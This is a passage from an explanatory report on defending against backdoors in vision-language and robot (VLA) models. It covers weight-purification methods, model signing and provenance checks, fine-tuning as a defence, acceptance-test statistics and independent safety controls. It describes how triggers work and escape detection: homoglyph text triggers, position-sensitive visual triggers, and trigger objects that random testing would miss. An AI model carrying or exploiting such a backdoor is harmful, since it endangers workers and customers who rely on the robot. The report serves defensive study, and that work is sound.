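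*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) describes OrthoPurify, which looks for the backdoor in the changes that fine-tuning made to the weights. It takes the difference between the suspect weights and the trusted weights that fine-tuning started from, and splits it into directions, each a pattern of change across many weights. When Yang and colleagues compared backdoored and clean fine-tuning, most of the main directions were within 30° of their clean counterparts. One was more than 70° away from anything in the clean version, and removing it reduced the attack success rate to almost zero.

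The defender has no cleanly fine-tuned model for this comparison, so OrthoPurify makes a rough substitute by training the trusted weights for 2 to 16 steps on a few clean examples. This is enough because the main directions appear very early in training. The method then removes any direction more than 50° from the clean ones:

W_purified = W − ΔW · D · Dᵀ

The columns of D are the suspicious directions, so the formula subtracts only the part of the change that lies along them.

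Yang and colleagues report that this brought the ASR close to zero for six attacks on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL. They also measured how much of the change along the suspicious directions remained after OrthoPurify and after other defences, including further fine-tuning on clean data. At most 17% remained after OrthoPurify, compared with at least 93% after each of the others. This is further evidence that clean fine-tuning can leave the weights behind a backdoor almost unchanged.

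| | CleanSight | OrthoPurify |
|---|---|---|
| What the defender needs | Clean examples and access to attention | Clean examples and trusted starting weights |
| When it acts | On every input | Once, before use |
| What remains in the weights | The whole backdoor | Little of it, if the method works |
| Cost while the model runs | A check on every input | None |

Both methods assume that the attacker tampered only with the fine-tuning, mainly of the projector, and that the original vision encoder and language model are clean. They therefore suit a company that outsourced its fine-tuning, but not a team that fears a poisoned backbone. In that case the starting weights would already contain the backdoor, and OrthoPurify would find nothing suspicious in the difference between them and the fine-tuned weights.

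The two papers tested models that caption images and answer questions, and the attacker's aim was to make the model output a fixed sentence. Robots raise further difficulties for both methods. CleanSight could flag normal behaviour as an attack, since a robot model may need to focus its attention on the object it is about to grasp. Fu and colleagues found that clean robot models can give task objects a lot of attention, and that a backdoor need not take over attention completely. If CleanSight's threshold let 1% of clean inputs exceed it, a robot that ran its model once a second would also lose part of its view about every 100 seconds.

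OrthoPurify would have to handle a much larger change in the weights. A team could compare OpenVLA with Prismatic-7B, the VLM it started from, but the difference contains everything the model learned from robot data. A few training steps on a small dataset might not reproduce all the useful directions in that change, and removing the unfamiliar ones could remove skills along with the backdoor. A newly added action head has no trusted starting weights for comparison.

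A convincing robot test would apply each method to an INFUSE model that a customer had already fine-tuned on clean data. Researchers would measure whether the robot completed its tasks again with the trigger present, not only whether the attack success rate fell. They would also measure success without the trigger on tasks that were not in the defender's clean examples. Testing against GoBA as well would show whether the method works on a backdoor that leaves the robot's movements smooth and purposeful.

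## What a team can do when it cannot audit the model

Suppose a small firm makes robot arms that move parcels from a conveyor belt to trolleys in warehouses. It has found a VLA similar to OpenVLA on a public hub and plans to fine-tune it on 150 of its own demonstrations. The firm has never dealt with the research group that published the model, and it can't see how the group trained the model or how others trained the VLM it is built on. It still has to choose a checkpoint, fine-tune it, test the robot and plan for the possibility that the model misbehaves.

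### Checking where the model came from

A team should start by checking that it has the file the publisher meant to release. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a signing tool, notes that nothing on the public hubs showed whether an uploaded model matched what its creators had intended when they trained it.

The simplest check is to compare hashes, or file fingerprints. If the hash of the team's copy matches the one the publisher lists, the copy is almost certainly identical to the file the publisher hashed. This detects a damaged or altered download, but an attacker who controls the page could replace both the file and the listed hash.

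A digital signature solves that problem by adding a secret key. The publisher signs the model with the key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for this from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The format lists the hash of every file in the model, and one signature covers the whole list, so the check fails if an attacker swaps a configuration file, even if the weights are unchanged.

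The format accepts several kinds of key, including certificates that publishers issue to themselves. With a self-issued certificate, a valid signature shows only that the holder of a certain key signed the files, so the firm would have to confirm in some other way, perhaps through the research group's university website, that the key belongs to the group.

According to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a valid signature guarantees only that nobody changed the files between signing and checking. It doesn't guarantee that the model performs well or is robust, because those properties depend on the training and the data. The paper warns that an insider could tamper with a model after training but before publication, so it advises producers to sign as early as possible and says a further signature at publication is also useful.

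The major hubs handle signing differently. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF describes a prototype for Google's Kaggle that signs models automatically when their authors upload them. This makes signing easy, but the signature can't reveal changes made before upload. On Hugging Face, publishers can sign each commit (a recorded change to a repository). Hugging Face's documentation page *Pickle Scanning* states that such a signature guarantees a file's origin but not its safety.

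The firm should also pin the model it downloads to a commit hash, which always identifies the same version. Labels such as "main" or "v1.0.0" can later point to different files, so an attacker who took over the research group's account could deliver a malicious model under a familiar label. Bandit's *B615*, an automated check for Python code, flags downloads that rely on these labels. Hugging Face's *Loading models* recommends pinning to a commit hash for models that come with their own code, because the code may change after the user has reviewed it. Pinning ensures that the firm deploys the version it tested, but it does not remove any backdoor already in that version.

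According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub also scans every file for malware at each commit. A separate scan, which Hugging Face warns is not foolproof, lists the outside functions that a pickle file calls. Both scans look for malicious programs, so they would not recognise a backdoor in the model's weights, even in a safetensors file.

#### What a bill of materials adds

A bill of materials for a model is an inventory of its parts and their origins. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of what one should contain. It includes each model's producer, version, hash and lineage (the earlier model it was fine-tuned from), along with details of the training and datasets. CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* describes a common file format with fields for similar information, including a model's ancestors and training data.

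The inventory is most useful to the firm after somebody discovers a problem. If researchers found a backdoor in a vision encoder, the firm could look up which of its robots contain that encoder and contact the customers. Without an inventory, it would have to work out from old notes and web pages which earlier models each of its models was built from.

However, the entries are only as reliable as the person who wrote them. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* describes how the publisher fills in the base model and training datasets on Hugging Face. Sharif notes in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that CycloneDX and a similar format, SPDX, record a model's lineage without cryptographic proof. The G7 list includes a signature by whoever wrote the inventory, which proves who made the claims but not that they are true.

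#### Why clean paperwork is compatible with a backdoor

If a member of the research group planted a backdoor before the group signed the model, the firm could do every check correctly and find nothing wrong. The hash would match, the signature would be valid, and the pinned version would be the backdoored one. The bill of materials could still list the real base model and datasets.

CoSAI also describes signed claims about how a producer made a model, for example that a certain process turned certain inputs into this file. Such a claim is more informative than a signature on the weights, but users still have to trust the producer unless someone independent watched the training or can repeat it. A hash of the training data has a similar weakness, since a dataset with two poisoned demonstrations still has a valid hash. CoSAI answers that a publisher caught making false claims will lose users'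 trust. That deters established companies more than it deters someone with a new account, and it depends on somebody finding the backdoor.

If the research group says it froze the vision encoder, the firm can check this by comparing the encoder's weights with those released by its original developer. The weights should be the same apart from any change in number format, and any other difference would need an explanation. A match would show that the research group had not tampered with the encoder, though the original developer still could have. The check doesn't work for modules that the group trained, because training legitimately changes their weights.

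### Using fine-tuning as a defence

The firm has to fine-tune the model anyway, so it can choose a method partly for how likely it is to remove a backdoor. Training all the weights, or full fine-tuning, has the best support, although most of the evidence comes from outside robotics. It weakened a backdoor in LLaMA far more than LoRA did, but the INFUSE backdoor still worked on π0.5 after what may have been full fine-tuning.

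The extra computation is modest, so the firm would probably worry more about the robot losing abilities. The firm's 150 demonstrations show only parcels and trolleys, and long training on such narrow data could make the robot worse at handling anything else, much as training on driving questions made a copy of AutoMoT's VLM worse at counting objects.

A higher learning rate or a longer run would probably damage both the backdoor and the useful skills. The firm could protect the skills by mixing in general robot demonstrations, but this might also protect the backdoor, because the weights would change less. No published study appears to have measured this trade-off in a VLA, so the firm can't look up a setting that removes most backdoors while preserving enough of the skills.

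Replacing whole modules is more drastic. It certainly removes whatever was in the old weights, but an attacker may have planted the backdoor elsewhere.

| What the firm replaces | What it would leave in place | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Action head | Any backdoor in the backbone, such as INFUSE's | Small, since popular recipes already do this |
| Vision encoder, using the original developer's copy | Backdoors in the projector and language model, or in the original encoder | Later modules must adapt to different features |
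| Projector | Backdoors in the encoder and language model | The model must relearn how images relate to language |
| All the robot training, restarting from the VLM | Backdoors in the VLM or the robot data | Weeks of training on a large computer |

Replacing OpenVLA's projector would remove the weights where BadVLA hides its backdoor. But that projector was trained on a large collection of images and text before any robot data, and 150 parcel demonstrations are probably too few to train a new one. For the second and third rows, there seem to be no published measurements of how well the backdoor is removed from a VLA or how much ability the robot loses.

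Only the option in the last row avoids relying on the research group's training entirely. OpenVLA's robot training used about 21,500 GPU-hours, compared with 40 to 120 for fully fine-tuning the finished model. A small firm could afford to train something closer to SmolVLA, but that would be a different, smaller model, and the firm would have to deal with the risk of poisoned demonstrations itself.

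A team that cannot audit the model can still test whether its planned fine-tuning would remove a known backdoor. An engineer could plant a harmless one in an isolated copy of the model, such as one that makes a simulated arm stop when a chosen object is in view, and then fine-tune that copy as planned. If the backdoor survived, the team would know not to rely on this training as a defence. If it disappeared, the result would apply only to backdoors of that kind, and a real attacker might have used a more persistent one.

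### What acceptance tests can find

After fine-tuning, the firm puts the robot through 300 test runs, and all of them succeed. Statistics gives this result a precise meaning. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

The firm can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, but only in conditions like those it sampled, with the same kinds of parcels, lighting, objects and instructions.

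Now suppose the model has a backdoor and its trigger appears in one scene in 10,000. The chance that 300 random runs include the trigger at least once is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.03

So the tests would miss the trigger about 97% of the time. Even if the backdoor worked every time the trigger appeared, it would add only 0.01% to the overall failure rate, far below the 1% that the tests can rule out. The firm would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of meeting the trigger at least once. At a minute each, those runs would take three weeks of testing around the clock.

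The robots would encounter the trigger much sooner in use. If the firm sold 20 robots that each moved 1,000 parcels a day, they would encounter it about twice a day. An attacker could also choose a trigger object that never appears in a warehouse and bring it in on purpose. No amount of random testing in the warehouse would then find the trigger.

A perfect score is also unlikely. A robot that succeeds 95% of the time would fail about 15 of the 300 runs, and an engineer would have little reason to notice a sixteenth failure caused by a trigger. The firm should save the recordings and repeat each failed run with the same objects in place. If the robot keeps failing, the engineer can remove the objects one at a time. If removing a particular object repeatedly stops the failures, that object deserves investigation, though unfamiliar objects can disrupt clean models too. Running the same scene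 on another publisher's model, fine-tuned on the same demonstrations, would help distinguish a trigger from an object that is only unfamiliar.

#### Testing with unusual objects and instructions

The firm can improve its chances of seeing a trigger by choosing test scenes deliberately. If it placed ten different unfamiliar objects around the edge of the workspace in each run, without repeating any, 300 runs would cover 3,000 objects. If the trigger were one of those objects, it would be certain to appear, compared with the 3% chance in random scenes.

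A trigger might not activate the backdoor even when it appears in the scene. The red dot in *DropVLA* stopped working when it moved from the corner of the image to the centre, and other backdoors need two conditions at once. Ten objects in one scene may also hide one another from the camera. The firm could repeat the runs with the objects in different places, but it can't cover every combination of object, position and lighting. Simulation would allow many more runs, although a trigger planted with real photographs might not work on simulated images.

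Testing the model with different instructions has a similar problem. Briglia and colleagues point out that an attacker could choose a trigger character that looks like an ordinary letter but is encoded differently. Someone reading the instruction would see nothing odd, and a tester who tried hundreds of wordings would never type that character.

The firm has more control over text than over what the camera sees. A parcel robot can take its orders from warehouse software, which could use a fixed list of instructions written only in ordinary characters. The firm could then test every instruction on the list. A text trigger outside the list would never reach the model, and a trigger word on the list would appear in the tests. This wouldn't suit a robot that has to follow free speech, and it doesn't protect against visual triggers.

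A team should be careful about inferring a backdoor when a model fails after a command is reworded. In their survey of robots controlled by language models, Huang and colleagues report that changing "pick up" to "grab" in a command can change a robot's behavior even without an attack. A backdoor is a more likely explanation if one particular word causes the failure in many otherwise different instructions.

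### Limits that do not depend on the model

Since neither the paperwork nor the tests can rule out a backdoor, the firm needs ways to reduce the harm if one activates. Run-time detectors may help, but they can miss triggers or react too late. Conventional safety controls restrict what the robot can do, regardless of what caused the model's output.

These controls should run on a separate device from the model, with their own sensors. If they ran on the same computer, malicious model code might switch them off. Huang and colleagues describe a common kind of attacker who knows which language model a robot uses but has no access to its motor controllers or hardware safety filters. Keeping the systems apart helps prevent someone who has only poisoned the model from gaining that access.

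#### Speed, force and space

A speed limit reduces both the energy of a collision and the distance the arm needs to stop. If the safety system takes T seconds to react and the brakes then slow the arm at a steady rate a, the stopping distance from speed v is:

d = vT + v² / (2a)

An arm moving at 2 metres per second needs 0.6 metres to stop, given a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking of 5 metres per second squared. At 1 metre per second, it needs 0.2 metres and has a quarter of the kinetic energy.

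A workspace limit uses the arm's measured joint angles to keep it inside a defined region. A force limit stops the motors when the arm presses too hard against something. This limit gives less protection if the robot is holding something sharp, because even a small force can cause an injury.

A fixed boundary isn't enough when people and trolleys move around. Huang and colleagues note that an instruction such as "move forward" may be safe in an open space and catastrophic near a person. The firm therefore needs a collision check that compares the arm's planned path with the current positions of people and objects. It should use a separate sensor, such as a laser scanner, so that one trigger can't corrupt both the plan and the check.

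#### A simpler backup controller

The firm could also install a backup controller that takes over when the model's commands become dangerous. Engineers call this a Simplex architecture. The VLA normally runs the robot, while a small monitoring program checks each command. If the next command would put the arm in a state from which the backup could not bring it to safety, the monitor rejects the command and hands control to the backup.

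At 1 metre per second, the arm needs 0.2 metres to stop, so the monitor would have to act more than 0.2 metres before the edge of the permitted region. The backup needs no learned model. It might slow the arm, lower the parcel to the nearest clear surface and wait for an operator. Its rules are simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly, which they can't do with a VLA's seven billion weights.

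If the backup's monitor is too cautious, the robot will stop often and customers may be tempted to switch the monitor off. An attacker could also use the trigger to force repeated stops, as with run-time detectors.

#### Harms that stay within the limits

Some attacks can cause damage without exceeding any of these limits. For example, if an attack opens the gripper at a height of 1.5 metres, the parcel hits the floor at about 5.4 metres per second, however slowly the arm was moving. The firm would need a separate rule that lets the gripper open only over a trolley and close to its surface. The gripper should also keep its hold if the power fails, or an emergency stop could drop the load.

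| What the backdoor does | Control that would help | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Swings the arm quickly towards a worker | Speed limit and collision check | A slower contact, or one the sensor doesn't see |
| Presses a parcel against an obstacle | Force limit | Damage to a fragile parcel below the limit |
| Opens the gripper in mid-air | Rule on where the gripper may open | A drop inside the permitted area |
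| Moves the wrong parcel smoothly and slowly | Barcode scan before release | A parcel with the wrong label |
| Stops working when the trigger appears | None of these | Delays until an operator intervenes |

Slow mistakes are hard to catch because the safety system would need information about what the robot was supposed to do. Putting a parcel on the wrong trolley is mechanically identical to putting it on the right one. A warehouse can check the placement fairly easily with a barcode scan that doesn't involve the VLA. A household robot told to tidy a kitchen has no comparable record of where everything belongs, so its developers would find such a check much harder to write.

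### What EU law and vehicle standards require

Of the main texts, only the EU AI Act names the problem directly. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, their developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to the manipulation of training data and of "pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning)". The article doesn't prescribe a test for backdoors or set a limit on how much of one may remain.

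Article 25 requires a company that sells a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers, so that it gets the information and technical access it needs to comply. But the article exempts suppliers who publish components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. If the research group released its VLA under such a licence, it might not have to give the firm that information or access, and the firm would still be responsible for the finished robot.

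These duties apply only if the robot's AI counts as high-risk. Under the 2024 text, AI in a regulated product is high-risk if it is either a safety component or the product itself, and if an outside body must assess the product. A VLA that only moves parcels, with a conventional safety system around it, may not meet both conditions.

The 2026 Omnibus, an EU law that amends the Act, postponed the high-risk duties. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that the law had entered into force and set new dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in regulated products, so it applies to any robot that these duties cover.

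Where the Act lists machinery matters as much as the date. The 2024 text listed it in Section A of Annex I, where Article 15 applies directly to high-risk systems. Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to products in Section B, so the EU has to write the Act's requirements into the rules for each product. The firm should check where the amended annex lists machinery before treating Article 15 as binding.

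The EU Machinery Regulation will apply to the robot from 20 January 2027, whatever the robot's status under the AI Act. It requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard, though it doesn't mention model poisoning. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against corruption, and the machine must be able to identify the software it needs to operate safely. A pinned version and a bill of materials would help with that identification. For machines with "self-evolving" behaviour, the regulation also requires controls that keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. It is debatable whether this requirement covers a VLA whose weights don't change after sale, but the workspace limit and barcode scan would be sensible either way.

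The AI Act lists road vehicles in Section B, so Article 15 doesn't directly bind a carmaker that builds a VLA into a car. However, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

UN Regulation No. 155 is currently the main cybersecurity law for cars. It requires a carmaker to run a cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to each vehicle type and manage those that come from suppliers. The regulation doesn't mention model poisoning, but a thorough assessment of a car with a downloaded driving model would almost certainly have to cover it. Carmakers must also show how they manage their dependence on "contracted suppliers", a term that fits a parts manufacturer better than an anonymous account on a model hub.

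ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard that carmakers often use to help meet the UN regulation, is more practical on this point. It calls for customers to assess a supplier's cybersecurity capability and agree who is responsible for which work. For off-the-shelf components, the carmaker must collect the available security documentation and judge whether it is sufficient for the intended use. If it isn't, the carmaker must identify and do the missing security work itself. This would probably be the case for a public VLA with a valid signature but no training records.
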